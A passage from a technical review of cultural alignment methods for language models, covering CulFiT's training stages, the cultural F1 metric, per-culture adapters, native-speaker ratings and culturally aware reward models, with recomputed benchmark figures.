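| Chosen by the router (LRPO) | 34.60 | 8.65 | 38.25 | 47.65 | 32.15 |

The router beats a fixed mix with 75 percent English by only 0.26 points, so most of the benefit comes from mixing languages at all. About 70 percent of LRPO's gain over GRPO comes from the mathematics test. The router improves cultural performance most clearly on CARE-pro, but a fixed mix did better on CARE.

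The gain also depends on a short round of supervised fine-tuning that teaches the model to answer in a requested language. This step alone raised the average from 28.64 to 30.39. Without it, LRPO scored 30.44, about the same as GRPO.

The router learns which language earns the model the highest rewards, which is not necessarily the language of the culture in question. For questions about China it came to favour Chinese, but for questions about France it shifted towards Spanish. The higher rewards may only reflect which language the model writes best.

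### Multilingual is not multicultural

The main objection to relying on translation is that language is a poor stand-in for culture. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested whether models that are better at a language also come closer to its speakers' values. Without naming a country, they prompted models in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese to imagine surveying a group of people on a topic, and compared the share of imagined respondents in favour with the real share in the World Values Survey.

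In Google's Gemma models, better language skills correlated with a closer match to local values in all four languages. In OpenAI's models, the correlation was positive for English, not statistically significant for Danish and Portuguese, and negative for Dutch. Five of the six models matched American values better than local ones when they answered in Dutch, three did in Danish, and none did in Portuguese. A model's consistency in answering the same question predicted its closeness to local values better than its language skills did.

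With only three models per company, the negative result for Dutch could easily be an accident of those models. The study also covers only four languages, all of European origin, and its models are now old. Still, it shows that better language skills don't automatically bring closer values. CulFiT adds cultural content as well as languages, so the study isn't direct evidence against it.

*MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests cultural knowledge with 1,064 short factual questions that native speakers wrote in 11 languages from local sources. Doubao-2.0-Pro, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, beat GPT-5.5 by 55.7 to 44.5 on the Chinese questions but lost by 34.0 to 62.4 on the Korean ones. In a separate check, translating the questions into English raised the score only from 21.1 to 25.5, so weak language skills can't explain most of the failures.

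Claude Opus 4.7 scored 68.9 in French and 11.3 in Chinese. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to uneven cultural coverage, but the model probably declined to answer many questions that it could have got right. It gave no definite answer to 39 percent of all the questions, and the previous version scored 43.9 in Chinese.

Romanou and colleagues classify MMMLU as centred on the United States, because translating an American sociology exam question into Korean doesn't make it about Korea. By this standard, CulFiT's MMLU test measures multilingual ability more than cultural knowledge.

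Language and culture also don't match one to one. Feng and colleagues give Malay as the language for Singaporean culture. Malay is the national language, but most Singaporeans mainly speak English or Mandarin at home. Conversely, a question in Spanish about speed limits or professional licences has different answers in Spain and Mexico, so leaving out the country name, as Yoo and colleagues did in Korean, would work badly in Spanish. Training questions in a widely shared language should name the country, and data for a multilingual country should include the languages people there actually use.

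Researchers can also find where translation would help by asking the target model each question in English and in the local language before training. If it answers correctly only in English, translated examples give it practice in the local language. If it answers correctly only in the local language, as with the Yin-Yang school, the English example is the one that helps. If it is wrong in both, training has to supply the fact itself, and the first priority is a reliable source text.

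Checking the translations by hand is practical for at least some languages. The linguists who worked with Liu and colleagues revised about 76 examples per working day. At that rate, one person could correct CulFiT's average of 880 examples per language in about 12 working days. It would make sense to start with the languages that the generator model handles worst.

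## Training on critiques and then on preferences

Feng and colleagues train the target model with SFT on the critique data, then with DPO on pairs of answers. They choose the pairs using cultural F1, which sometimes gives a good answer a low score.

### What the model learns from in each stage

In SFT, the model learns to produce the reference answer $A_g$ from the question $Q$, its own answer $A_t$ and the critique $C$, so training lowers

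$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(A_g \mid Q, A_t, C).$$

The appendix of the CulFiT paper instead lists all four texts as outputs. This is almost certainly a slip, but it could mislead someone repeating the work. A model trained that way would learn to write critiques, which has worked well in mathematics, but it would also be trained to reproduce its own faulty answers, which would reinforce the mistakes in them.

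The DPO stage uses 16,334 pairs of answers. Feng and colleagues select pairs in which the model's answer has a cultural F1 below 0.7, so the better answer in each pair is presumably the reference answer and the worse one is the model's own. This saves work because nobody has to rank the answers, but it also means the reference answer is always treated as better, even when it contains an error.

The prompt in this stage is presumably just the question. If so, DPO is the only stage that trains the model on the task users will give it, since SFT always provides a critique to work from. The paper doesn't specify whether the model's answers in the pairs were generated before or after SFT. Answers from before SFT would be less useful, because DPO would then discourage mistakes that the model may no longer make.

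### How cultural F1 works

To compute the score, a language model reads each knowledge unit of the answer and decides whether it matches any reference unit. If the answer has $m$ units, $p_i$ is 1 when unit $i$ has a match and 0 when it doesn't. The same is done in reverse for the $n$ reference units, which gives $r_j$. Then

$$S_p = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i, \qquad S_r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j, \qquad S_{F1} = \frac{2\,S_p\,S_r}{S_p + S_r}.$$

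$S_p$ is the precision, $S_r$ is the recall, and $S_{F1}$ is their harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low.

Suppose the model's answer to the question about the Indonesian birthday present has four units, the reference has five, and two of them match. Precision is 2/4 = 0.50, recall is 2/5 = 0.40, and F1 is 0.44. That is below 0.7, so the pair goes into the DPO data.

Including the three easy labels for cultural group, topic and language in the F1 score can change which pairs the researchers keep. If the same answer had one more matching fact, F1 would be 0.67 without the labels and 0.80 with all three labels correct. Including them would therefore remove a pair in which the model had missed two of the five facts.

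### What the score gets wrong

Even a true statement lowers the score if it isn't in the reference answer. In one of the paper's examples, an answer states that basketball is gaining popularity in Afghanistan among both men and women. The judging model rejects this because the reference units don't cover it.

Long answers suffer most from this. An answer might have twelve correct units, five of which cover everything in the reference. Recall is perfect, but precision is 5/12, so F1 is 0.59. Getting all three labels right raises F1 to just under 0.70, but the pair stays in the training data. DPO would then make a complete and correct answer less likely because it contains more than the reference.

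This doesn't seem to have made CulFiT's answers much narrower. With Llama 3.1 as the target model, the DPO stage raised precision on GlobalCultureQA by 0.7 points and recall by 1.4.

The score can also be too lenient. The paper's example of a successful match concerns a group of learning centers in Afghanistan. According to the answer, they aim to improve literacy, "particularly women and children". None of the eight reference units mentions women or children, but the judging model accepts the whole statement. It cites a unit about why the centers were founded as its reason, although a different unit, about improving literacy, is a closer match.

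So an extra detail can pass unchecked or count as an error, depending on how the generator model splits the sentence. If "the centers focus on women and children" had been a separate unit, the judging model should have rejected it.

Repetition can raise the score too, because several answer units may match the same reference unit. An answer that makes one correct point in four ways has a precision of 1, but its recall would still be low, which limits how much the score rises.

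A better judging prompt would offer three choices: supported by the reference, contradicted by it, or not covered. The evaluation could then leave units in the last group out of the precision calculation or check them against another source. The judging model should also have to quote the reference unit that supports each detail.

### The choice of 0.7

Feng and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.5 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1 and tested each resulting model on CulturalBench. A threshold of 0.7 worked best, and including answers that scored around 0.9 made the model worse. They suggest that DPO works better when the two answers in a pair differ a lot, because small differences make the mistakes hard for the model to identify.

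That is plausible. An answer that scores 0.9 also consists mostly of points that match the reference, and DPO would lower the probability of the whole answer, including those points.

But a higher threshold also admits more pairs, and the researchers don't say whether they kept the number of training examples the same. They also compared thresholds on CulturalBench, one of the benchmarks they use for their main results, so CulFiT's score on it may be slightly inflated. Their version of the benchmark has 1,224 questions, which gives a score of 73 percent a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way, so the differences between neighbouring thresholds may be due to chance.

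### How much training the model received

Both stages train a LoRA adapter of rank 16 for 1,000 steps with a batch size of 16, on eight NVIDIA L40S GPUs. The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, is $10^{-5}$ in SFT and $5 \times 10^{-6}$ in DPO.

It is unclear whether the batch of 16 is the total or the number per processor, and the answer changes the amount of training eightfold:

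| | Examples available | Passes if 16 is the total | Passes if 16 is per processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 45,484 | 0.35 | 2.8 |
| DPO | 16,334 | 0.98 | 7.8 |

The DPO figures suggest that 16 is the total, since training would then cover the pairs almost exactly once. Otherwise it would make nearly eight passes, which would be unusual for DPO. If 16 is the total, however, training never used about two-thirds of the SFT data, and Feng and colleagues could have saved much of the cost of writing and translating it.

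The number of passes also affects what the test of the translations measures. If the English-only version also ran for 1,000 steps, it saw about 63 percent of the English examples, compared with about 35 percent in the full version. The comparison would then measure the effect of replacing some English examples with translations, which is a fairer test than removing data.

### What each stage adds

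To measure how much each stage contributes, Feng and colleagues removed the SFT data written for the target model in one version and the DPO data in another. They report that performance dropped more without the SFT data. The published scores support this on CANDLE500, a set of 500 multiple-choice questions based on CANDLE, and on CulturalBench, but not on GlobalCultureQA.

In five of the eight rows below, the published GlobalCultureQA F1 is about a point lower than the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which it should equal. For Llama without DPO, a precision of 74.07 and a recall of 69.84 give 71.89, but the published F1 is 70.81. Perhaps the researchers averaged the F1 of individual questions in some rows and calculated F1 from the average precision and recall in others. The second column of scores gives the harmonic mean for every row.

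| Model | GlobalCultureQA, published | GlobalCultureQA, recomputed | CANDLE500 | CulturalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 64.5 | 65.6 | 72.4 | 66.5 |
| with CulFiT | 72.9 | 72.9 | 81.2 | 73.1 |
| without the SFT data | 70.9 | 70.9 | 78.6 | 69.1 |
| without DPO | 70.8 | 71.9 | 80.0 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5 | 66.8 | 67.9 | 76.0 | 68.9 |
| with CulFiT | 68.8 | 69.8 | 79.6 | 72.9 |
| without the SFT data | 68.3 | 68.3 | 76.4 | 70.9 |
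| without DPO | 67.6 | 68.7 | 78.2 | 71.0 |

The recomputed scores again support the claim that SFT matters more than DPO. Removing the SFT data lowers Llama's score by 2.0 points and Qwen's by 1.5, while removing DPO lowers them by 1.0 and 1.1. The recomputation also reduces CulFiT's total gain for Llama from 8.4 points to 7.3.

Most of these differences are small. For Qwen on CulturalBench, the two reduced versions are 0.1 points apart, or about one question. The clearest difference is for Llama on the same test, where removing the SFT data lowers the score by 4.0 points and removing DPO lowers it by 1.2.

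The comparison also can't separate the effects of the training methods from those of the facts in the data, because the two stages use different source texts. Removing the SFT data removes the training on CANDLE, so a larger drop on CANDLE500 is expected. Using the same questions in both stages would give a better comparison.

The gains from the two stages also overlap. On CANDLE500, Llama gained 7.6 points without the DPO stage and 6.2 without the SFT data, but only 8.8 with both. A team that can run only one stage could probably keep most of the improvement, and SFT looks like the safer choice.

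### One model for all cultures or one for each

CulFiT trains a single model on data about more than 100 countries. The alternative is to train a separate model or adapter for each culture, so that the right answer for one country can't interfere with the right answer for another. Li and colleagues introduced this comparison in 2024 by training one CultureLLM model for each of nine cultures and another, CultureLLM-One, on all of the data.

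Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CuMA*, make a theoretical case for separation. Suppose half of a training set strongly agrees with a statement and the other half strongly disagrees. A model that can represent only one central view will settle in the middle, where hardly anyone is. If each group's views follow a bell curve and the two centres are $\delta$ standard deviations apart, the midpoint is less common than either centre by a factor of about

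$$2\exp\left(-\frac{\delta^2}{8}\right).$$

At a distance of 6, this is about 2 percent.

The proof applies to a model that predicts answers with a single bell curve and has no information about who is asking. A language model can give high probabilities to both "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree", and its prompt can name the country, so experiments are needed to find out whether cultures interfere with each other in practice.

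Sun and colleagues' method trains eight adapters together. A router uses the text and a description of the user, such as their age, country and religion, to choose two adapters for each token. On a test of predicting people's survey answers, Qwen3-8B scored 40.1 percent with a single adapter, 45.5 percent with all its weights trained, and 50.6 percent with the eight adapters.

When the router didn't use the user description, the score was still 47.1 percent, so about two-thirds of the gain over a single adapter didn't depend on separating people by background. Some of that gain may come from size, since the eight adapters and their router have about eleven times as many trainable weights as the single adapter.

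The router also slows the model down. In a smaller version of the method, the first token took 125 milliseconds, compared with 46 for a single adapter, and the model generated 21 percent fewer tokens per second after that. Memory use rose only from 15.4 to 16.2 gigabytes. A bigger drawback may be that the method needs personal information, which users may not want to give.

Other experiments show little or no benefit from training separate models. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 3 on its own culture-dependent answers and measured how closely it matched survey responses on a 100-point scale. The joint model for 18 countries scored 67.29, slightly higher than the separate models at 66.75 and the untrained model at 66.22. With only a fifth of the data, the joint model scored 65.52 and the separate models 66.19, so the joint model needed more data to improve on the untrained one. Xu and colleagues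 suggest that training on many cultures together helps a model learn how they relate.

Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *CoCoA* that a joint adapter can keep most of the benefit but may apply preferences where they don't belong. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to prefer local foods, names and places when a sentence points to a culture, and to have no preference otherwise. For example, the model should rank *sikhye*, a sweet rice drink, above espresso in a sentence about a typical Korean dessert drink, but favor neither in a sentence about someone drinking alone at home.

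The table shows how often the model ranked the Western option above the local one, averaged over ten languages.

| Training | Sentence points to a culture (ideal: 0) | Neutral sentence (ideal: 50) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 | 43.4 |
| One adapter per language | 15.2 | 50.3 |
| One adapter for all ten | 17.2 | 56.2 |

The joint adapter achieved 91 percent of the improvement in the first column, but it favoured Western options too often in neutral sentences. This is partly due to tuning, because Lee and colleagues adjusted the training settings for four of the ten separate adapters. Without those adjustments, the separate adapters' neutral score would have been 53.5. The remaining 2.7 points could come from interference between languages.

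The experiment is also an easy case for a joint adapter, because the language of the sentence usually reveals the culture. Interference could be worse if all the questions were in English and didn't name a country.

### Task-aware culture management

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*, combine separate adapters with training data made for particular tasks. Like Adilazuarda and colleagues, they doubt that survey answers alone prepare a model for practical tasks. Their method, CultureManager, works as follows:

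1. GPT-4o reads a few unlabelled examples of the task and writes web searches about the culture. Some concern the task, and others concern the culture in general.
2. A search program retrieves web pages, and GPT-4o summarises them.
3. GPT-4o turns the summaries into labelled examples in the format of the task. For spam detection, for instance, each example is a message labelled 1 or 0. This produces about 1,000 examples per culture.
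4. The researchers train a LoRA adapter for each culture and leave the original model unchanged.
5. When a user enters a text, the original model first names the culture that fits it best, and the program switches on that adapter. If no culture fits, the original model answers without an adapter.

Zhang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B in Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, Spanish and Turkish on ten classification tasks, such as detecting hate speech, gender bias or spam. They also tested Qwen2.5-7B on the hard version of CulturalBench for five countries. For comparison, they trained the models on answers to 50 survey questions, with and without the rewording that Li and colleagues use. The table gives the usual classification F1, not cultural F1, averaged over the five cultures or countries.

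| Training data | Separate or joint | Classification tasks | CulturalBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.3 | 42.2 |
| Survey answers | Separate | 43.5 | 47.2 |
| Survey answers | Joint | 39.9 | 49.8 |
| Survey answers with rewording | Separate | 47.9 | 53.1 |
| Survey answers with rewording | Joint | 50.2 | 54.0 |
| CultureManager | Separate | 54.9 | 60.0 |

CultureManager did best on both tests. It came first in eight of the ten individual comparisons, with its largest leads on the Chinese tasks and on questions about South Korea. But some scores varied widely between runs. On Chinese gender bias, the average was 35.6 with a standard deviation of 14.9 over five runs.

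The survey results don't support the researchers' claim that cultures interfere with each other. Joint training had the higher average in three of the four comparisons. With reworded data, it was ahead for six of the ten cultures and countries.

Zhang and colleagues have better evidence from their data. When they trained one model on all the CultureManager examples for the classification tasks, its performance fell more than in the survey comparisons. But the tasks differed between cultures, so the joint model had to learn ten tasks as well as five cultures. The researchers suggest that the variety of task formats made the interference worse. Giving every culture the same tasks would show how much of the interference comes from cultural differences.

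The model picked the adapter for the correct culture more than 95 percent of the time on most tasks, though less often for spam. The choice was easy in these tests because the classification texts were in different languages. A question in English about what to bring to a dinner would be much harder to assign to a culture.

A larger model may need the adapters less. With Llama-3.3-70B, CultureManager averaged 67.6 on the Arabic tasks, while a detailed prompt without training reached 67.2. On the Bengali tasks, CultureManager scored 50.7 and the untrained model scored 33.0, which fell to 18.2 with the same kind of prompt. Training may therefore be most worthwhile for cultures that the model knows poorly.

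### The cost of separate adapters

The adapters need little storage. A rank-16 adapter for all the attention layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the setup Lee and colleagues use, has about 13.6 million weights. At two bytes each, that is 27 megabytes, so adapters for 100 countries would take up less than 3 gigabytes.

Zhang and colleagues don't report what CultureManager costs to run. Every new combination of culture and task requires more web searches and calls to GPT-4o, and every user request requires an extra call to choose the adapter. But developers can add or correct a culture without retraining the others, whereas a joint model may change its answers about Korea after further training on Kenya.

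Separate adapters would suit CulFiT badly because it has little data for each country. Its 45,484 SFT examples cover more than 100 countries, an average of fewer than 455 per adapter, which is less than half of what CultureManager uses. No single adapter fits questions about several cultures, such as the one on hijab rules, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test such questions. A sensible compromise would be to train one model on everything and add a separate adapter for a culture only if it does clearly better on questions written by people from that culture.

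## Who judges the answers: native speakers or reward models

Preference training requires deciding which of two answers is better. CulFiT uses cultural F1, a score that compares each answer with a reference answer written by a model. Researchers can instead ask people from the culture or train a reward model. People notice faults that the reference answer doesn't cover, but they are expensive, so researchers hire only a few, who may not be typical of their country. A reward model can rate a million answers cheaply, but any mistake it has learned about a culture affects all of its ratings.

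### Ratings from a few native speakers

In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) collected 3,490 questions in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, along with 31,700 answers rated by native speakers. Most of the questions came from existing collections of human-written instructions, which contain little about culture. Only 457 of the 14,210 examples in the largest Arabic collection were about culture. Native speakers wrote 646 more questions on social norms and everyday habits, taking ideas from online posts about culture shock.

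Nine models answered each question. The annotators ranked the answers and rated them from 1 to 10 for how well they fit local expectations. The highest- and lowest-rated answers formed a pair for preference training.

Only nine people did the main rating: two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese. The Chinese and Arab annotators were university students, and the Japanese were graduates who had spent time abroad. As a check, another nine people each rated answers to 75 questions. Agreement between the two groups was 0.84 for Chinese, 0.86 for Arabic and 0.92 for Japanese, out of a maximum of 1.

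These figures are very high, but the task made agreement easy. The answers came from models as different as GPT-4o and Mistral-7B, and most people can tell a good answer from a very poor one. The researchers also left out controversial topics. High agreement among graduates therefore doesn't mean they speak for their country. Yao and colleagues, who recruited more than 150 people per culture, found that using only some demographic groups shifted their estimates of a culture's values. The choice of groups matters more for opinions than for proverbs or the names of dishes.

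### What the ratings added

Guo and colleagues trained four small models and tested them on 150 new questions in each language. People supplied the training signal, but GPT-4o scored the test answers from 1 to 10 by comparing them with human-written ones. Its scores correlated at 0.93 with those of native annotators.

The table shows two of the twelve model-language combinations and the average over all twelve, calculated from the published scores. In role-play prompting, the model answers in an assigned role.

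| Training | Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B, Chinese | Llama 3.1-8B, Chinese | Average of all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Plain | 7.29 | 3.78 | 4.19 |
| SFT on the reference answers | Plain | 5.40 | 3.81 | 3.69 |
| DPO on native ratings | Plain | 7.61 | 4.89 | 4.57 |
| MAPO, without native ratings | Plain | 7.64 | 4.75 | 4.46 |
| None | Step-by-step reasoning | 7.67 | 3.89 | 4.32 |
| None | Role-play | 7.94 | 4.09 | 4.26 |
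| DPO on native ratings | Role-play | 7.88 | 5.09 | 4.63 |

DPO raised all twelve scores, though some only slightly. Mistral-7B's Japanese score, for example, rose from 2.34 to 2.35. If a question's score typically changes by 2 or 3 points between two versions of a model, the margin of error for the average change over 150 questions is about 0.4 points. Many of the gains are smaller than that, but all twelve scores are unlikely to have risen by chance.

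SFT lowered scores sharply. Qwen's Chinese score fell from 7.29 to 5.40, and it fell to 5.09 when SFT used Alpaca's general instructions instead, so the cultural content was not the problem. These models had already been trained extensively to write helpful answers, and SFT on a small set of plainer texts may have undone some of that training. In CulFiT, SFT helped more than DPO, perhaps because a strong model had written the reference answers in a style that suited the target model.

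MAPO is the most useful comparison for deciding whether native ratings are worth paying for. It used the same questions as DPO but took its preferences from the model, and it still achieved about 70 percent of DPO's average gain. The two methods differ in other ways too, but the result suggests that much of the benefit came from training on the questions.

Guo and colleagues also compared their data with general preference data. Their ratings did better than a translated version of UltraFeedback in seven of eight comparisons, by 0.26 points on average. The general datasets had 3 to 17 times as many pairs, as they stress, but only in Arabic and Japanese; the translated Chinese sets were 10 to 30 percent larger. The datasets differ in the subject of their questions as well as in who rated the answers, so the comparison can't show that native raters are better than automatic ones.

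Across the twelve cases, those that started above 5 points gained 0.36 on average from training, and those that started below 4 gained 0.39. These averages do not support the researchers' conclusion that training helps strong models and does little for weak ones. Mistral's results fit that conclusion, but Llama started almost as low in Chinese (3.78, against Mistral's 3.53) and gained the most of all.

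The narrower claim that preference training can't supply missing facts is better supported. Mistral's score on questions about Chinese people, places and things fell from 3.03 to 2.43, and Qwen's score on the Arabic ones fell from 4.65 to 4.55. A single pair of answers does little to teach a model a name it has hardly ever seen.

### Mixing native and foreign questions

In another experiment, Guo and colleagues trained Llama on pairs about the local culture, pairs about foreign cultures, or an even mix of the two, keeping the total number of pairs the same. In the Chinese sets, even the pairs about Germany or the United States were in Chinese. The mix gave the best scores on the local culture, and foreign pairs alone gave the worst.

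The size of the effect is unclear because the paper describes the same figures in two ways. The introduction presents the increases from 4.69 to 4.87 in Chinese and from 2.98 to 3.50 in Arabic as the benefit of mixing. A later section presents the same increases as the benefit of adding native pairs to foreign ones.

Under the second reading, training on questions about other countries would already have raised Llama's score on Chinese culture from 3.78 to 4.69, so most of the gain would come from learning to write better answers in Chinese. But in Arabic, the same training would have lowered the score from 3.30 to 2.98.

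### Prompting and larger models

A good prompt can work better than training. Qwen scored 7.94 on Chinese culture with role-play prompting alone, 7.61 with DPO alone, and 7.88 with both. But the same kind of prompt lowered Gemma2-9B's Arabic score from 5.33 to 4.07.

On average, the two prompting methods added about 0.1 points and DPO added 0.38. The better of the two prompts beat DPO in five of the twelve cases, although choosing the prompt after seeing the scores favours prompting. Prompts cost little to try, so it makes sense to test several in each language before paying for ratings.

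Choosing a larger model made a bigger difference than this training. Without it, Qwen2.5-72B scored 8.61 on Chinese culture, GPT-4o 8.73 and DeepSeek-V3 9.16. All of these models date from 2024, so the main reasons to train a small model now are cost, privacy and the need to run it locally. But size alone isn't always enough, since Gemma2-27B scored 6.97, hardly more than the trained 9B version at 6.90.

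Pretraining on more text in the language also helped far more than training on ratings did. Llama 3.1-8B scored 2.63 on Japanese culture, and DPO raised this to 3.11. A version with extra pretraining on Japanese text scored 5.69 before DPO and 6.01 after, which put it ahead of Llama 3.3-70B without DPO, at 5.82.

### What native speakers know best

Guo and colleagues asked native annotators how many questions they could answer without looking anything up. For each question, the researchers also had GPT-4o score the web pages that Google returned, and kept the best score. The table shows the results for Chinese.

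| Type of question | Known to annotators | Best web page, 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday common sense | 100% | 2.90 |
| Social norms | 96% | 2.69 |
| Language and proverbs | 56% | 6.53 |
| Opinions about cultural things | 53% | 4.53 |
| Cultural people, places and things | 50% | 5.63 |

Annotators knew most about the subjects on which web pages were least useful. The pattern was similar in Arabic, where annotators knew every answer about norms but only 20 percent of those about language and proverbs. In Japanese, annotators again knew norms and common sense best, but web pages scored poorly on every subject.

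The language of the question matters for the same reason. The models usually did better in the local language than in English, especially in Chinese and on proverbs and slang, but the gap was smaller for common sense. For web searches, English sometimes did better. For example, English pages were better on whether the time on a Chinese cinema ticket is when the trailers or the film starts. Locals seldom write down what everyone around them knows, while foreigners ask about it online.

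### How reward models choose

CARB, a test by Zhang and colleagues, measures how well reward models recognise culturally suitable answers. It covers ten cultures and four domains: common knowledge, values, safety and language. For each of 8,576 questions, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing would score 25 percent.

Strong models wrote the good answers using a suitable cultural reference. To get bad ones, the researchers gave models a reference that didn't match the question, so an answer about Indonesian gifts might draw on German customs. Three people checked 200 sets per culture and agreed on more than 80 percent. GPT-4o checked the full collection.

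The best model, Qwen3-235B, scored 76.5 percent, and GPT-4.1 scored 75.9. Both are generative models, which write out their assessment. The best classifier-based model scored 73.0. Models scored highest on safety and lowest on values. The low scores on values may be partly due to the task, since there is no single correct opinion for a country.

A reward model's CARB score predicts how useful it is in training. Zhang and colleagues trained the same 8B model with 17 different reward models and tested the resulting models on cultural tasks. CARB scores explained over 60 percent of the variation in performance, while scores on a translated general test explained less than 10 percent. GPT-4o graded some of these tasks and also helped build CARB, so part of the link may come from GPT-4o's own preferences.

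To find out what reward models react to, the researchers altered answers to 300 questions about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish-speaking cultures. Suppose an answer is "In Indonesia, the host puts the present aside and opens it later." The four alterations would be:

- **Changed content:** "In Indonesia, the host opens the present at once."
- **No cultural label:** "The host puts the present aside and opens it later."
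- **Different language:** the same answer in Spanish.
- **Different wording:** "Indonesian hosts wait before unwrapping a gift."

Only changing the content makes the answer wrong, so that change should affect the score most. It did for the best of the five classifier-based reward models and the best two of the five generative ones. The other seven models' scores changed more with the label, language or wording than with the content. Training a chatbot with one of those seven could teach it to mention Indonesia often without teaching it what Indonesians do.

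The test is a little unfair, because an answer in the wrong language is worse for the user. For the generative models, the researchers also measured the probability the model assigned to each answer rather than which answer it would pick. But neither problem explains why so many models were more sensitive to a missing label than to a reversed custom.

### Making the reward model state its criteria

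Zhang and colleagues tried to fix this with Think-as-Locals, a method that trains a generative reward model to write down cultural criteria before it chooses. For a question $q$ and two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, the model writes its criteria $z$ and then a verdict $\hat{j}$. The correct verdict is $j$. Part of the reward is for getting the verdict right:

$$R_{\text{corr}} = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } \hat{j} = j, \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

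The other part measures how much the criteria raise the probability of the correct verdict, averaged over its tokens:

$$R_{\text{appr}} = \frac{1}{|j|}\sum_{t} \left[ r_\theta(j_t \mid q, y_1, y_2, z) - r_\theta(j_t \mid q, y_1, y_2) \right].$$

Suppose the model gives the correct verdict a probability of 0.55 without criteria and 0.85 after writing that Indonesian hosts usually wait to open gifts. It receives a reward of 0.30 for the criteria, equal to the increase in probability, and another 1 for a correct verdict. The researchers train the model on both rewards with GRPO.

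The second reward depends on whether the criteria lead to the right verdict, not on whether they are true. A made-up reason, such as a belief that opening gifts early brings bad luck, would earn the same reward as a true one if it led to the right verdict. Native speakers could check a sample of the criteria fairly quickly.

On the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB, the method raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 62.6 to 78.8 percent. The trained model was also more sensitive to changes in content and less sensitive to surface features. But RM-R1, a rival method, reached 75.5 percent when the researchers retrained its 7B Qwen model on their own data. Most of the gain therefore probably came from the data and from reasoning training in general, and about 3 points from the new reward.

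That data includes the native ratings from Guo and colleagues. Native speakers can therefore rate a few thousand answers, and a reward model can apply their judgments to many more.

*When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this combination on Chinese social-media posts. One post uses the word for "metre" as slang for money, so a literal translation becomes a question about how many metres something cost. Three standard measures of translation quality gave badly flawed translations higher scores than flawless ones. The researchers trained an 8B model on 13,128 translations that people had rated from 0 to 3. After training, the model matched the human rating exactly 45 percent of the time, up from 32 percent.

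Training with an often slightly wrong judge as the reward model cut the share of poor translations from 25.6 to 4.9 percent under a separate evaluation. So even such a judge can provide a useful signal if its errors don't all point the same way. Giving the untrained model short notes on the slang raised its score to 44 percent, almost as much as training did. But the method for writing the notes uses the human rating, so they may have revealed part of the answer.

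### Judging with and without a written norm

Automatic judges do much better when they are given the right answer. Arif and colleagues gave two models a documented norm and asked whether a reply followed it. The models agreed with human labels about 86 percent of the time. When a model disagreed with the human label, it was usually stricter.

Finding mistakes without such help is much harder. For *JuICE* (2026), 44 native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh marked cultural and language errors in 1,050 long answers. The best automatic judge had an F1 score of 0.51 at finding the same passages. No automatic judge found more than 48 percent of the errors the speakers had marked.

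The judges were fairly good at noticing wrong facts and bad grammar, but they often missed unsuitable associations and missing context. One story set in Indonesia described jasmine as a pleasant city smell, although Indonesian readers associate it with funerals. The best judges caught only 19 to 31 percent of cases where an answer left out something essential. Explaining the types of error and giving examples raised one judge's F1 score only from 0.43 to 0.44.

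Checking answers one claim at a time, as CulFiT does with its knowledge units, didn't solve the problem. When the researchers checked claims against Wikipedia, they got an F1 score of 0.20. An answer can also strike a local reader as odd even if every statement in it is true.

Finding the exact faulty passage is harder than comparing two answers, so these scores don't mean that judges would pick the wrong answer half the time. The dataset includes only errors that every human checker accepted, so some of the judges' "false alarms" may have been real faults.

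Model judges also agree with people more in some cultures than in others. *CuBEs* (2026) reports that this agreement was highest where people agreed with each other, which suggests that some of the judges' apparent errors reflect real disagreement within a culture. But *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), a study of AI-generated stories for five African communities, found a gap that such disagreement doesn't explain. Luo and AmaXhosa raters agreed among themselves about equally well, yet the judges' scores had a correlation of at least 0.82 with the Luo ratings and at most 0.40 with the AmaXhosa ones. The models probably contained less information about AmaXhosa culture.

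Some language models score answers far too high when used as judges. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash gave average scores about ten times as high as a human annotator's on two of four criteria, but it agreed closely with the annotator on a third. The study used only one annotator and an old judge, so it is weak evidence about current models, but it shows why a judge needs testing on each criterion separately.

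### Rewards based on norms and rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the usual reward as a weighted sum,

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s(c_k, x, y),$$

where $s$ is the score of answer $y$ to question $x$ on criterion $c_k$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that criterion. For the birthday question, a rubric might give 0.7 for advising the host to open the present later and 0.3 for suggesting that they thank the guest. An answer that only recommends thanking the guest would earn 0.3.

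Rubrics make it easy to see why an answer lost points, and local people can correct a rubric that is wrong. But models can learn to repeat a rubric's keywords or to write long answers that touch on every criterion. Shan and Shao point out that a criterion such as "respectful" means different things in different languages. They propose rubrics that keep shared criteria, such as accuracy, separate from local ones, such as the right level of formality, but they haven't tested such rubrics.

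Native experts wrote pass-or-fail criteria for 31 prompts in *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a test of Saudi dialect and culture. Each prompt had to require knowledge that a routine web search wouldn't provide. The researchers used the criteria for testing, but such criteria could also serve as training rewards.

In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on something similar, scores based on written norms. They took 1,629 norms from existing datasets and had models write situations in which a norm applies but isn't stated. This gave 4,192 questions about 19 cultures. Many models answered them, and a GPT model that could see the norm scored the answers from 1 to 5. The reward model then learned to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair without seeing the norm.

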